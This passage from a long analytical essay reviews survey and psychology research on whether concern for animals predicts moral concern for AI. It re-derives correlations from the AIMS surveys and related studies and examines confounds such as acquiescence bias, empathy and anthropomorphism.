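| Welfare is a top social issue | 2023 | 29% | 37% | 34% | .28 |

So people differ in how much moral consideration they give to non-human things in general. But each average correlation covers three pairs: animals with the environment, animals with AI, and the environment with AI. Animals and the environment probably correlate most strongly, because many people think of both as nature, so the correlation between animals and AI is likely lower than the average.

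The researchers also published adjusted degrees of freedom, which reflect how unevenly the three ratings relate to each other and can be used to estimate how much lower the correlation between animals and AI is. If answers about all three are equally spread out, and AI is equally related to animals and to the environment, the 2021 figures for the moral circle question imply a correlation of about .65 between animals and the environment, but only .18 between animals and AI. The 2023 figures imply .64 and .13. If answers about AI had twice the variance of the others, which is plausible because so many people agree about animals, the correlation between animals and AI would be about .29 in 2021 and .24 in 2023.

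A reasonable estimate of the correlation between these two questions is therefore .1 to .3. If the correlation is .20, someone with above-median concern for animals has about a 56% chance of having above-median concern for AI, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Correcting for noise would raise the estimate. If each question had a reliability of .60, a correlation of .20 would become .33. The researchers' own correlations may differ from these estimates because they use weighted answers and whole indices rather than single questions.

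Concern for one kind of AI predicts concern for another much better than concern for animals does. The same calculation for the eleven kinds of AI gives an average correlation of .59 in 2021 and .54 in 2023. Differences between respondents accounted for more than half of the variation in ratings, while differences between kinds of AI accounted for only about 5%. Some of this consistency probably comes from the format, since respondents rated a list of similar items on the same scale. Even so, people seem to have a fairly general attitude to machines, and their attitude to animals is only loosely related to it.

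### Later waves

The 2023 wave used almost the same method as the 2021 wave, and Pauketat and colleagues found significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons. Respondents felt more threatened by AI, thought current AI had more of a mind, and showed more moral concern for animal-like companion robots. The gap in moral concern between animals and AI remained large (see the table above). The Sentience Institute also ran a supplementary survey between May and July 2023 that focused on AI safety, regulation and language models.

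The third main wave, in November and December 2024, tested how much the results depend on who takes part. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the questions to 1,099 people recruited through Ipsos, the polling company behind the earlier samples, and 1,510 from Prolific, a website that many psychologists use to find participants. Both samples were meant to represent the public, but they differed significantly on 82% of the items. Moral concern for AIs averaged 2.51 in the Prolific sample and 2.94 in the Ipsos sample. Differences in demographics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of that gap.

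The Prolific sample also contained fewer meat-eaters (86%, against 90%), so the sample with more vegetarians and vegans cared less about AI. Vegetarians could still care more about AI than meat-eaters do within each sample, because the samples differed in many other ways. But the difference between the samples suggests caution about applying correlations from Prolific studies to the whole public.

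### Do vegans care more about AI?

In the 2021 data, being vegan predicted more moral consideration of AI in a regression that held other characteristics constant, including age, gender and political orientation. Pauketat and colleagues see this as further support for the idea of spillover. They argue that veganism usually involves a sense of obligation to animals but not necessarily to every being that can feel, so a link with concern for AI suggests something more general.

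The link didn't appear on every measure. In Mendelová's summary of the results, vegans scored higher on the treatment of sentient AI, protection from malevolence, activism and mind perception. She doesn't list veganism among the predictors of caution or of moral concern for the eleven kinds of AI. Mind perception is a belief about what current AI can do, not a form of concern, so vegans showed more concern on three measures, all of which mostly describe the AI as sentient.

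We would expect that pattern if vegans care about suffering wherever it occurs and doubt that factory robots or video game characters suffer. But vegans also attributed more of a mind to current AI than other people did, which should have raised their concern for those AIs too. The missing effect is also weak evidence if the survey included hardly any vegans.

The 2021 sample probably included hardly any vegans. If their share was the same as in the 2024 Ipsos sample, there were about six. Vegans made up 0.5% of that Ipsos sample (five or six people) and 1% of the 2024 Prolific sample (about fifteen). Mendelová chose not to test diet because so few respondents avoided meat.

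With six vegans, the 95% margin of error around their average would be roughly 0.8 standard deviations in either direction, so only a large difference would be statistically significant. If vegans cared somewhat more about AI, a sample this small would usually fail to detect the difference, and any significant result would overstate it. One or two unusual respondents could also produce the whole result. With twelve vegans, the margin would still be almost 0.6.

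If concern for animals explains the finding, vegetarians should also care more about AI than meat-eaters do, though perhaps by a smaller margin. Vegetarians made up 2.5% of the 2024 Ipsos sample, so there are more of them to study. Yet Mendelová's summary doesn't mention vegetarians on any of the measures, and it mentions pescatarians, who eat fish but not meat, only on activism. This makes me doubt that diet reflects a general concern for beings that can suffer. Diet is also a rough guide to concern for animals, since some people avoid meat for their health.

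The two-item animal score is better evidence because it uses everyone's answers, including those of the many meat-eaters who care about animals to different degrees. The vegan finding shows a link in the same direction but adds very little.

### Is there a group that cares about animals but not AI?

Mendelová looked for such groups with latent class analysis, a method that sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns of answers. She first analyzed different sets of questions separately. When she sorted people by their answers about animals and the environment, 48% strongly supported both, 39% somewhat supported them, and 12% were undecided. She then combined the results of five analyses into three overall groups.

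| Share of respondents | Attitude to animals | Attitude to sentient AI | Other characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | Strongly supportive | Mixed, but generally unwilling to call damaging or reprogramming it wrong | 51% are over 60, and 16% own advanced AI |
| 33% | Mixed, from undecided to strongly supportive | Supports safeguards and protection from cruelty, but tends to oppose legal rights | 40% are under 40, and 32% own advanced AI |
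| 28% | Mostly undecided, though some are strongly supportive | Supports safeguards and legal rights, but doubts that some harmful acts are wrong | 46% are aged 31 to 50, and 42% own advanced AI |

The people most supportive of animals are older and lukewarm about AI, while those most supportive of rights for AI own more of it and are undecided about animals. If these groups are accurate, a large minority care a great deal about animals but not much about AI, despite the positive correlation across the whole sample.

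But the descriptions of the groups contradict each other. Mendelová says the 28% group matches "almost perfectly" with the people who strongly supported activism for AI. In her separate analysis of activism, those people made up 24% of the sample, and only 17% of them owned advanced AI. Even if all of them were in the 28% group and everyone else in it owned advanced AI, only about 29% of the group would own it, but the table gives 42%.

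The results for attitudes to animals are also inconsistent. Only 12% of respondents were undecided about animals, but Mendelová names them as the best match for the 28% group and as one of the two best matches for the 33% group. The 39% who somewhat supported animals are not a main match for any group. I suspect some of the group labels were switched between the separate analyses and the combined one. If so, the table may list one group's opinions with another group's age and experience with AI.

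Even with correct labels, the analysis would have limits. Mendelová set the number of groups at three throughout so that she could combine them, and the final step used only each person's group membership, so it ignored differences within groups. These choices could partly explain a clear split between animal supporters and AI supporters.

The percentages she reports for individual questions are more useful here, because they show that at least half of respondents would include animals in the moral circle but not sentient AI. At most 13% could have included AI but not animals, since only 13% did not agree to include animals. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 5%.

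### Could the link come from how people answer?

One of Mendelová's analyses grouped people by their responses to six statements supporting various bans, such as a ban on developing AI sentience. The groups differed in how people answered rather than in what they thought. In one group, every statement drew both agreement and disagreement. Another group had no opinion on anything, and the third chose the extremes at both ends. Mendelová concluded that these topics don't divide the public into meaningful groups. It's also possible that many respondents had no settled views on such unfamiliar proposals and answered out of habit.

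Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is the response habit most likely to create a false link here, because agreement counts as concern on the two animal statements and on all six statements about the treatment of AI. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that this habit may have affected a survey that was almost entirely about sentient AI.

If acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements, accounted for a tenth of the variation in each score, it would create a correlation of .10 between two otherwise unrelated attitudes. To produce a correlation of .20 on its own, it would have to account for a fifth of the variation in both scores, which would take a strong habit. But the estimated link between concern for animals and concern for robots is weak enough that acquiescence could plausibly explain a good part of it.

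Two other results suggest that respondents were paying attention to what the statements meant. The first is that people who agreed more with substratist statements showed less moral consideration of AI. Acquiescence would have the opposite effect, since a person who agreed with everything would have scored high on both. So within the questions about AI, the content of the statements affected answers more than acquiescence did.

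The other result is that caution and concern were not correlated. Respondents also expressed caution by agreeing with statements, so a strong habit of agreeing should have produced a positive correlation there too. Perhaps the habit was weak. Or perhaps cautious people do care less about AI, and acquiescence hid this. The second explanation has some support, because more cautious people expected the welfare of sentient AI to matter less in the future.

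Neither result tests the animal score directly, because agreeing with either of its two statements counts as concern for animals. The public data would allow a better test, which is to correlate the animal score with substratism, where disagreeing shows concern for AI. If people who care about animals also reject substratism, acquiescence can't be the reason. Correlating the animal score with concern for the eleven kinds of AI would also help, since respondents answered those questions by giving an amount. That test would be weaker, though, because some people give high ratings on any scale.

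The order of the questions may also have strengthened the link. Everyone answered the questions about AI before the ones about animals. A respondent who had just included sentient robots in the moral circle might have felt inconsistent leaving out dogs, and so agreed more strongly about animals than they otherwise would have. The survey can't show how large any such effect was, because the order never varied.

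### Missing opinions, vague terms and stipulated sentience

Counting "no opinion" answers as neutral probably had the opposite effect. Pauketat and colleagues scored them as 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, because dropping those respondents would have shrunk the sample and might have biased it. But a person with no opinion isn't necessarily neutral, and giving them all a 4 doesn't measure how much each would care if they thought about it.

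Suppose that 17% of people have no opinion about AI but are otherwise like everybody else, and that the average answer is close to 4. Scoring those people at the midpoint multiplies the correlation by √.83, or about .91, so a correlation of .30 falls only slightly, to .27. The effect could be larger, or could raise the correlation instead, if people without opinions on AI also differ in how much they care about animals.

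Vague wording is harder to deal with. The survey defined "sentience" but not "moral circle" or "welfare", and Pauketat and colleagues accept that some respondents may have misunderstood. But an average of only 4% had no opinion on the two animal statements, so at most about 8% could have had no opinion on including animals in the moral circle, compared with perhaps 23% for AI. The phrase "moral circle" itself evidently didn't stop people from answering, so their difficulty seems to have been with applying it to AI.

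Some people may still have answered confidently while misreading "moral circle" as the set of beings that behave morally, or just as a term of approval. This could inflate the correlation, because they would misread the phrase the same way in both the AI and animal questions. The other matched statement has a similar problem. A person who calls many causes "one of the most important social issues" will say it of both animals and AI, while someone who cares about both but worries more about war will agree with neither statement.

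Most of the AI statements in AIMS are about machines that can suffer, so the survey gives much better evidence about concern for sentient AI than about concern for the robots people own today. Pauketat and colleagues recognise that these statements may have seemed irrelevant to people who think AI can never be sentient. In the 2021 wave, 35% of respondents thought AI could be sentient, 42% were unsure and 24% thought it couldn't.

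People who rejected the premise may have given AI low scores however much they cared about animals, which would weaken the correlation. In the previous section's hypothetical population, where everyone weighs suffering equally whoever suffers, the correlation would be .67 if the 24% who rule out AI sentience scored AI at zero, and .34 if those who are unsure did too. A modest correlation in AIMS could therefore come from people who care about suffering in general but disagree about whether the premise makes sense. It could also come from a weak general disposition or from acquiescence.

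The survey data could help separate these explanations, because respondents also said whether they thought AI sentience was possible. If disbelief weakens the link, concern for animals and concern for sentient AI should correlate much more strongly among the 35% who accept the possibility than among the 24% who reject it. If the two correlations were about the same, disbelief would be a poor explanation for why so many people care about animals but not AI.

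## Which traits could make the two concerns go together or come apart?

The AIMS figures suggest that concern for animals and concern for AI correlate at between .1 and .3, so we need to explain both why the link exists and why it is so weak. A shared trait such as empathy could produce the link without either concern causing the other.

### How a third trait produces a correlation

Suppose the two concerns correlate at .40 and each correlates at .50 with empathy. If empathy were the only thing connecting them, they would correlate at .50 × .50 = .25. The partial correlation estimates how strongly the two concerns would still correlate among people with the same level of empathy. Write A for concern for animals, R for concern for robots and T for the trait:

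partial r = (r_AR − r_AT × r_RT) / √[(1 − r_AT²) × (1 − r_RT²)]

In this example, the partial correlation is (.40 − .25) / √(.75 × .75) = .15 / .75 = .20. Empathy accounts for part of the link, and something else must account for the rest. To explain a correlation of .40 completely, a trait would have to correlate at about .63 with both concerns. To explain a correlation of .20, which is closer to what AIMS suggests, it would have to correlate at about .45 with both.

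Noise in the measure of the trait makes the partial correlation too high. If the empathy scale had a reliability of .70, its true correlations of .50 with the two concerns would appear as .42, and the partial correlation would be .27 rather than .20. A researcher might then look for a second shared cause to explain a link that empathy had produced.

The formula also can't show whether mind perception causes both concerns or is a step by which one causes the other. Perhaps caring about animals leads people to notice signs of feeling in machines, and therefore to care about machines. Controlling for mind perception would shrink the correlation in that case too, even though concern for animals had caused concern for robots.

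### The fullest test of traits and concern for AI

Pauketat and Anthis recruited 300 Americans through Prolific to find out what predicts moral consideration of AI. They removed 17 who failed an attention check. The remaining 283 had an average age of 34, and 60% were women. They were fairly liberal, averaging 2.96 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

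They added predictors to a regression in six steps, from general traits to feelings about AI. The table shows how much more of the variation in three outcomes each step explained. Moral exclusion is low concern for AI, measured by disagreement with statements such as "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". Future mind perception is how far people expect future AI to think and feel. Moral expansiveness is the total score on the twelve-item version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale.

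| Step | Predictors added | Moral exclusion of AI | Future mind perception | Moral expansiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demographics, including diet and politics | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | Thinking about the future, abstract thinking | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 3 | Social dominance orientation, science fiction fan identity | 11% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | Human-centric norms, anthropomorphism, global citizenship, openness to experience, techno-animism | 21% | 12% | 5% |
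| 5 | Affinity for technology, substratism, perceived overlap between humans and AI, two kinds of threat | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 6 | Positive and negative emotions towards AI | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| All | | 70% | 44% | 17% |

Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups dominate others. Techno-animism is the belief that artificial things can contain a spirit or life force.

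The next table gives the standardised coefficients for the main traits. A coefficient of .30 means that people one standard deviation higher on the trait score .30 standard deviations higher on the outcome, holding constant the other predictors in the same and earlier steps. For moral exclusion, a negative coefficient means more concern for AI.

| Trait | Moral exclusion of AI | Future mind perception | Moral expansiveness |
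|---|---|---|---|
| Substratism | .48 | −.30 | −.18 |
| Techno-animism | −.38 | .28 | .02 |
| Science fiction fan identity | −.36 | .30 | .07 |
| Positive emotions towards AI | −.29 | .19 | .08 |
| Anthropomorphism | −.07 | .08 | .07 |
| Social dominance orientation | .02 | −.10 | −.02 |
| Affinity for technology | −.04 | −.02 | .11 |
| Realistic threat (for example, to jobs) | .06 | −.10 | .02 |
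| Identity threat (to what makes humans special) | .01 | .13 | .07 |

The first four traits significantly predicted the first two outcomes. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no other result in the table remained significant, nor did substratism's link with moral expansiveness.

The coefficients partly depend on the order in which the predictors were added. The one for substratism controls for science fiction, but not the other way around. Some predictors also overlap with the outcome. Someone who agrees that artificial beings always count for less than humans has more or less said already that fairness doesn't apply to them. Positive emotions included compassion and respect for AI, which are close to forms of concern. So substratism and positive emotions predict concern for AI well but don't explain much about where it comes from.

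### What this study can show about animals

Pauketat and Anthis didn't set out to compare concern for animals with concern for AI. Their moral expansiveness total and three other measures mix animals with machines or with other causes. The anthropomorphism score adds up answers about cheetahs, robots and other things. The human-centric norms scale combines questions about whether the people who matter to the respondent eat meat and whether they think robots can't have feelings. The donation amount pools gifts to animal charities with gifts to organisations such as the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Life Institute.

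None of these scores can test whether concern for animals and concern for robots vary together. For instance, a high anthropomorphism score could come from someone who sees minds in animals but not in machines, or from someone who sees some degree of mind in both.

The researchers suggest that moral consideration may generalise from animals to AI, or the other way round. They point out that people who donated more tended to exclude AI less (r = −.15) and to support policies protecting it (r = .13). But these correlations are small, and generosity could explain them equally well. The average gift was only 29 cents out of a possible $2.

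Diet is a slightly better test. Avoiding animal products was the strongest predictor of donations, so it probably reflects concern for animals in this sample. But people who avoided them scored only 0.18 points lower than meat-eaters on excluding AI, on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 lower to 0.32 higher. This is consistent with a modest link or none, so it doesn't strengthen the finding about vegans in AIMS.

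The most useful evidence comes from a factor analysis, which groups items that tend to correlate into factors. An item's loading on a factor shows how closely the two are tied. The chimpanzee and the chicken loaded at .57 and .49 on a factor made up mostly of humans, such as neighbours, refugees and people of a different religion. "Robot" and "AI" loaded at only .13 and .16 on the same factor. They were tied more closely to a factor that included an apple tree, and to one about rights and fairness for AI.

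We can turn these loadings into rough correlations by multiplying two items' loadings on each factor and adding the results. This gives about .20 for each pairing of an animal with a machine, and just under .40 for the chimpanzee with a neighbour or a refugee. The calculation treats the six factors as unrelated, but the researchers allowed them to correlate, so the real figures could well be higher. Some people may also be generous with the inner circles whatever they are rating, which would raise all these correlations. Still, .20 is in the middle of the range estimated from AIMS. The raw data are public, so anyone could calculate the actual correlations.

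If the loadings are a fair guide, people with above-average concern for chimpanzees are more likely to have above-average concern for refugees than for robots. There may be a general concern for outsiders, but concern for machines seems only weakly related to it.

### Empathy

Empathy is an obvious candidate for a shared cause. Amiot and Bastian (2017), in *Solidarity with Animals*, measured how close people feel to animals with five statements, such as "I feel a strong bond toward other animals". Closeness is related to moral concern, though not quite the same. Among 148 students in Montreal, those who felt closer to animals were less speciesist and felt morally obliged to show concern for more of 25 listed animals.

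In another of their studies, 365 people also completed a standard empathy questionnaire. Closeness to animals correlated at .30 with empathic concern, the tendency to feel for others who are suffering, but at only .10 with perspective taking and .02 with feeling distressed oneself. So closeness to animals seems to go with sympathy rather than skill at imagining another point of view. The sample was unusual, though, because the researchers recruited partly through animal organisations and at least 108 participants were vegetarian.

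The evidence about empathy and concern for robots is harder to compare. Pauketat and Anthis asked how much compassion people felt towards AI, which doesn't measure their general empathy. Other researchers have related empathy to how long people hesitate before striking a robot, but hesitation may not be moral concern. Amiot and Bastian didn't ask about concern for robots, so their data can't show whether empathy connects the two concerns.

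If empathic concern correlates at .30 with concern for animals, its missing correlation with concern for robots would have to be .67 for empathy alone to produce an overall correlation of .20 between the two concerns. That is very high for a personality trait. If the correlation with concern for robots were also .30, empathy would produce a correlation of .09, a little under half of the total.

Amiot and Bastian also found that closeness to animals was unrelated to closeness to humans among the Montreal students (r = −.02), which is another result that fits poorly with a general warmth towards others. In a different sample, people who felt closer to animals showed less prejudice against older people (r = −.27), so they weren't indifferent to humans. Feeling a bond with a group and thinking that its members should be treated well may be different things. That could also be why ratings of concern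 for chimpanzees and refugees go together, but ratings of closeness to animals and humans don't.

### Social dominance

A person who likes hierarchy might put animals and machines at the bottom of it. The evidence for animals is decent. Pauketat and Anthis cite earlier research that found a moderate correlation between social dominance orientation and speciesism. Amiot and Bastian found a weaker link in an online survey of 172 Americans, where people who scored higher on social dominance felt less close to animals (r = −.16).

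The evidence linking social dominance to attitudes toward AI is weak. In Pauketat and Anthis's sample, social dominance correlated with substratism (prejudice based on what a being is made of) at just .16, and it predicted none of the three outcomes in the tables above. Pauketat and Anthis had expected a stronger link, and they suggest that substratism may be psychologically separate from the preference for hierarchy.

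I am cautious about that conclusion because few people in the sample supported hierarchy (the average was 2.26 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.27). A sample with more supporters might show a stronger link. But hierarchy may also matter less for machines because people think of them as tools. Someone who believes strongly in equality between groups has no reason to object to a toaster's low status, and may see a robot in much the same way.

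### Anthropomorphism

Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley developed the most widely used measure of the tendency to see human-like minds in other things. *Who Sees Human?* (2010) reports that people's scores on this measure predict how much moral care and concern they show for an agent. The idea, as Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo put it in *Social Cognition Unbound* (2010), is that seeing an agent as humanlike affects whether we think it is worthy of moral care.

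Anthropomorphism would be a shared cause if the people who see minds in animals also saw minds in machines. The questionnaire gives some reason to doubt that. The HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025), a reference page for researchers in human–robot interaction, lists its fifteen items under two dimensions. Five items are about animals, such as whether a cheetah experiences emotions, and ten are about machines and nature, such as whether a car has free will or the wind has intentions. Only one is about robots. The database's reviewers note that the questionnaire's developers didn't explain how they decided on the number of dimensions, so the split between animals and everything else is open to question.

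Amiot and Bastian gave the questionnaire to their 365 participants and scored animals, nature and technology separately. Feeling close to animals correlated at .32 with seeing minds in animals, .12 with seeing minds in nature and −.05 with seeing minds in technology. The last correlation isn't significantly different from zero (95% confidence interval about −.15 to .05), so people who felt close to animals were little or no more likely than others to think that a computer has a mind of its own.

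This is the closest Amiot and Bastian's study comes to measuring both attitudes in the same people. But the technology items are about the minds of present machines, so an animal lover could get the lowest score on them and still want to protect a sentient AI.

Results from children point to the same separation. *Imagining Others' Minds* reports answers to a child's version of the questionnaire, with scores from 0 to 3. The children, who were 5, 7 or 9 years old, averaged 1.53 for animals and 0.59 for technology and nature. That is a gap between averages, but the published statistics also contain enough information to estimate the correlation. The test statistic implies 90 children, and dividing the gap by its standard error gives 9.45, so the differences between each child's two scores had a standard deviation of .94 × √90 / 9.45 = .94. The two scores themselves had standard deviations of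 .80 and .60. Therefore:

r = (.80² + .60² − .94²) / (2 × .80 × .60) ≈ .11

With so few children, the true correlation could be anything from about −.10 to .31. But if children had a single tendency to see minds everywhere, we would expect a much higher correlation.

Anthropomorphism predicted less than expected in Pauketat and Anthis's study, where it was related only to how people rated the minds and feelings of current AI. This may be because their anthropomorphism score included animal items, which would add noise if seeing minds in animals has little to do with seeing them in machines.

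### Mind perception

Anthropomorphism is a general tendency, while mind perception is a judgement about a particular being. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people can disagree widely about the same being's mind, sometimes despite biological evidence. In Pauketat and Anthis's sample, people who expected future AI to have more of a mind excluded AI less (r = −.58) and gave more support to policies protecting it (r = .60). The correlations were weaker for the perceived mind of current AI (r = −.41 and .43).

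These are much larger than the correlations for social dominance, but they aren't evidence of a shared cause. Mind perception could connect the two concerns only if people who see minds in animals also tend to see them in machines. The correlation is .32 between closeness to animals and seeing minds in animals, .11 between seeing minds in animals and in other things, and .58 between seeing minds in AI and caring about it. Multiplying these gives about .02 as a rough estimate of how much mind perception might contribute to the correlation between the two concerns. It is rough because the figures come from different samples, and the middle one from children. But even if the middle figure were .40, the product would be only .07.

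There is a good reason for the middle link to be weak. People mostly doubt that animals can reason and that machines can feel, and someone who readily attributes one of these abilities need not readily attribute the other. A machine's purpose also seems to matter. Pauketat and Anthis describe an earlier study in which people attributed more emotion to robots built for companionship than to robots built for profit.

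### Videos of animals and a kicked robot dog

In *Are They Really Trying to Save Their Buddy?*, Sueur, Forin-Wiart and Pelé (2020) showed the same people animals and a robot, so their study looks like a direct test. They recruited 2,160 people in France through social media and mailing lists. Participants watched videos of a sparrow, a macaque and an elephant, each with an unconscious companion that later regained consciousness. After each video, they answered three questions, such as whether the animal intended to save its companion. Then they watched an engineer kick a four-legged robot to show how stable it was, and reported what they felt.

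About 30% felt nothing when the engineer kicked the robot. The others most often reported sadness, followed by surprise and anger, and few were amused. Only 46% of those who felt something were sure their reaction was justified, compared with 85% of those who felt nothing.

Sueur and colleagues combined their questions about animals and the robot into a single score from 0 to 10. The nine animal questions could contribute up to nine points and the robot question only one, with a full point for sadness or anger. They don't report whether the people who saw more of a mind in the animals also felt sad for the robot.

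Members of animal protection associations had total scores about 8% higher than other participants, or half a point for someone with an average score. This difference could come entirely from the animal questions, so it may not mean that animal advocates also feel more for robots. People who worked with animals scored about 15% lower, and people with pets about 4% lower. Knowing animals well may make people more careful about what they read into behaviour, so a high score isn't a measure of caring about animals.

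The study has other limits as evidence about concern. Participants always saw the robot last, after three videos of animals in trouble, which may have made them more emotional. Feeling sad for a moment doesn't mean someone thinks the robot's treatment matters for its own sake. Many participants also had an interest in animals: 77% had a pet, 43% worked with animals and 27% belonged to an animal protection association.

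Sueur and colleagues could still learn a lot from their existing data by comparing how many association members and non-members felt sad or angry about the robot. With over 570 members in the sample, even a fairly small difference would show up.

### How much of the link could these traits explain?

Amiot and Bastian measured several traits alongside closeness to animals, and Pauketat and Anthis measured the same traits alongside concern for AI. For each trait, the table multiplies the two links to estimate the correlation the trait would create between the two concerns. The link with AI is a correlation with substratism for social dominance, and a regression coefficient for moral exclusion for the other traits.

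| Trait | Link with closeness to animals | Link with low concern for AI | Correlation it would create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −.25 | .17 | .04 |
| Social dominance orientation | −.16 | .16 | .03 |
| Anthropomorphism (all items) | .22 | −.07 | .02 |
| Openness to experience | .15 | .04 | −.01 |

Together, these traits would create a correlation of about .08 between the two concerns if the traits were unrelated to each other. But conservatives tend to score higher on social dominance, so those two traits overlap and the total should be lower. On the other hand, the regression coefficients hold other traits constant, which usually makes them smaller than simple correlations. If every trait's link with concern for AI were twice as strong, the total would be about .16.

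We can't rule out that several weak shared causes together produce most of a correlation of .20, but no single trait in the table comes close to doing so. Empathy might contribute more than any of those traits, and acquiescence bias could also contribute. The numbers fit better with several weak influences than with one strong disposition to care about all non-human beings.

### Traits that affect only one of the concerns

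Other traits may change how much people care about machines without affecting how they feel about animals. Interest in science fiction is the best candidate. Fans excluded AI from moral concern less than other people did, and expected future AI to have more of a mind. Pauketat and Anthis suggest that stories could increase concern by letting people identify with artificial characters. People who already sympathise with machines may also enjoy such stories more. In either case, there is no obvious reason for science fiction to change how people feel about animals.

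A trait that affects only concern for AI weakens the correlation between the two concerns, but only slightly unless its effect is large. If science fiction correlates at .36 with concern for AI and not at all with concern for animals, holding it constant raises the correlation only from .20 to .20 / √(1 − .36²) = .21. Such traits would have to account for half of the variation in concern for AI to reduce a true correlation of .28 to the observed .20.

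Affinity for technology, or being comfortable with and positive about it, mattered very little. Pauketat and Anthis made no prediction about it, because a person can love machines and still think of them purely as tools. Their results fit that view, so a technology enthusiast may have no more concern for robots than anyone else does.

Perceived threat from AI was also a poor predictor, although the researchers had expected people who felt threatened to care less. They suggest that the threat may need to be on people's minds to have an effect, for example after reading about workers losing their jobs to machines. Their measure of threats to human identity was also unreliable, with an alpha of .50. The relationship may also be curved, which a correlation coefficient can fail to show. Identity threat had a curved relationship with four of the outcomes, including moral exclusion and support for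 activism. The researchers had considered that people who feel moderately threatened might take AI seriously as a moral patient, while people who feel very threatened might turn against it.

Psychologists have also searched for traits that predict reactions to robots in general. They collected 149 feelings, thoughts and actions that British and American adults associate with robots in 28 areas of life, which fell along three dimensions: positive reactions, negative reactions and judgements of competence. They then tested 79 personality measures as predictors of these reactions and checked the best ones in a further sample. People who enjoyed taking risks and people whose parents had expected a lot of them reacted more positively. People prone to bad moods and people who scored higher on psychopathy reacted more negatively.

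The result for psychopathy is weak evidence that people with little empathy care less about robots, because the explanations that the researchers found support for have little to do with the robot's welfare. People with higher psychopathy scores were more often in an unpleasant mood, disliked other people's inventions and felt inferior to technology they hadn't mastered.

Anthropomorphism predicted both positive and negative reactions. Somebody who sees a mind in a robot may find it charming, sinister, or both. This is another reason to doubt that seeing a mind in a robot leads simply to caring about it. It also shows why general attitudes to robots are a poor measure of moral concern, since a person can dread a machine and still think it would be wrong to torture it.

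Love of nature could separate the two concerns much more than any of these traits, if it raises concern for animals and lowers concern for AI. It was strongly related to closeness to animals among the Montreal students (r = .59), and people who identified more with nature felt obliged to show concern for more animals even when closeness was held constant. If love of nature correlated at −.20 with concern for AI, it would lower the overall correlation by about .12. Pauketat and Anthis didn't ask about love of nature, so we can't tell from their study whether nature lovers care less about AI.

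## Is the link the same across countries and ages?

Both the AIMS team and Pauketat and Anthis surveyed American adults, so the estimated correlation of .1 to .3 between concern for animals and concern for AI may not hold in other countries or among children. Nobody seems to have run a study in two countries that measured both concerns in each participant. The next best evidence comes from studies that measured concern for robots along with traits that probably affect concern for animals too.

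### Care for robots in the US and Japan

The largest of these studies, *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* by Ikari, Sato and colleagues, covers 1,802 adults in the US and 1,979 in Japan. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and then 13 short vignettes in which somebody mistreats a robot like those in the pictures. Some vignettes describe physical harm, such as firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods or swerving a car to run one over. Others describe insults, such as telling a robot that it is too ugly to stand at the entrance. Participants rated each act from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). Their ratings were highly consistent across vignettes (alpha was .96 in the US and .95 in Japan), so people who objected to the violence generally objected to the insults as well.

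A high score on this measure isn't quite the same as moral concern. The robots in the vignettes aren't described as able to feel anything. A respondent might condemn leaving a robot out in the rain because it is somebody's property, or condemn shouting at one because the person shouting seems nasty.

Japanese participants objected more than Americans did (d = 0.54). With a difference that size, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time. But this only compares averages, so the traits that predict scores within each country are more useful here.

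Anthropocentrism is the belief that humans stand at the centre of the world and above other beings. Animism is the belief that things around us have life or a soul. Ikari and colleagues measured animism with statements about objects, such as one about feeling pity for something old when throwing it away, and combined the answers with scores on the anthropomorphism questionnaire described in the previous section. The table shows how each trait relates to care for robots, as a simple correlation and as a coefficient from a regression that controls for other traits.

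| Trait | US: correlation | US: coefficient | Japan: correlation | Japan: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic concern | .35 | .32 | .29 | .25 |
| Anthropocentrism | −.35 | −.22 | −.04 | −.06 |
| Animism | −.25 | −.07 | .24 | .19 |
| Experience with robots | −.35 | −.14 | −.05 | −.08 |
| Religious beliefs | −.06 | −.07 | .16 | .08 |
| Religious attendance | −.13 | −.02 | −.01 | −.02 |

(The main text of the paper drops the minus sign from the Japanese coefficient for anthropocentrism, but the appendix has it.)

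As the researchers had predicted, religious people cared less about robots in the US and more in Japan, but both effects were tiny. These estimates come from a model without anthropocentrism and animism. When the researchers searched for the best combination of predictors, it included those two but not religion. They suggest that religion works through these values. The correlations fit that idea, since religious beliefs correlated at .28 with anthropocentrism in the US and at .55 with animism in Japan, but a single survey can't show whether the religious beliefs or the values came first.

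The American result for animism is odd because Ikari and colleagues had expected animism to increase care for robots in both countries, and Pauketat and Anthis found that Americans who believe artificial things can contain a spirit exclude AI less. The difference between the two studies' scales may explain this, since someone who feels that her grandmother's ring holds part of her grandmother's soul may feel nothing similar about a robot. Another explanation, from Ikari and colleagues, is that Americans prefer a sharp line between humans and robots and are put off by robots that seem to cross it.

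Careless answers could also explain the negative correlation. If most attentive Americans condemned the mistreatment and rejected the animist statements, people who clicked at random would score near the middle on both. They would then look more animist and less caring than most others, which alone would produce a negative correlation. The same could happen with experience of robots, since few people build or program them and random clickers would appear to have more experience than most.

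The American data show signs of this problem. The researchers removed 222 Americans but only 46 Japanese participants for missing answers, irrelevant entries or the wrong country of residence or citizenship. Among the remaining Americans, animism and anthropocentrism correlated at .22, although animism blurs the line between humans and other things that anthropocentrism sharpens. The Japanese result for animism seems more trustworthy.

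### What these traits could do to concern for animals

Ikari and colleagues didn't measure concern for animals, so any conclusion about how it relates to concern for robots is an inference. In the US, people who put humans above everything else objected less to the mistreatment of robots. If putting humans first also lowers concern for animals, it would create a positive correlation between the two concerns.

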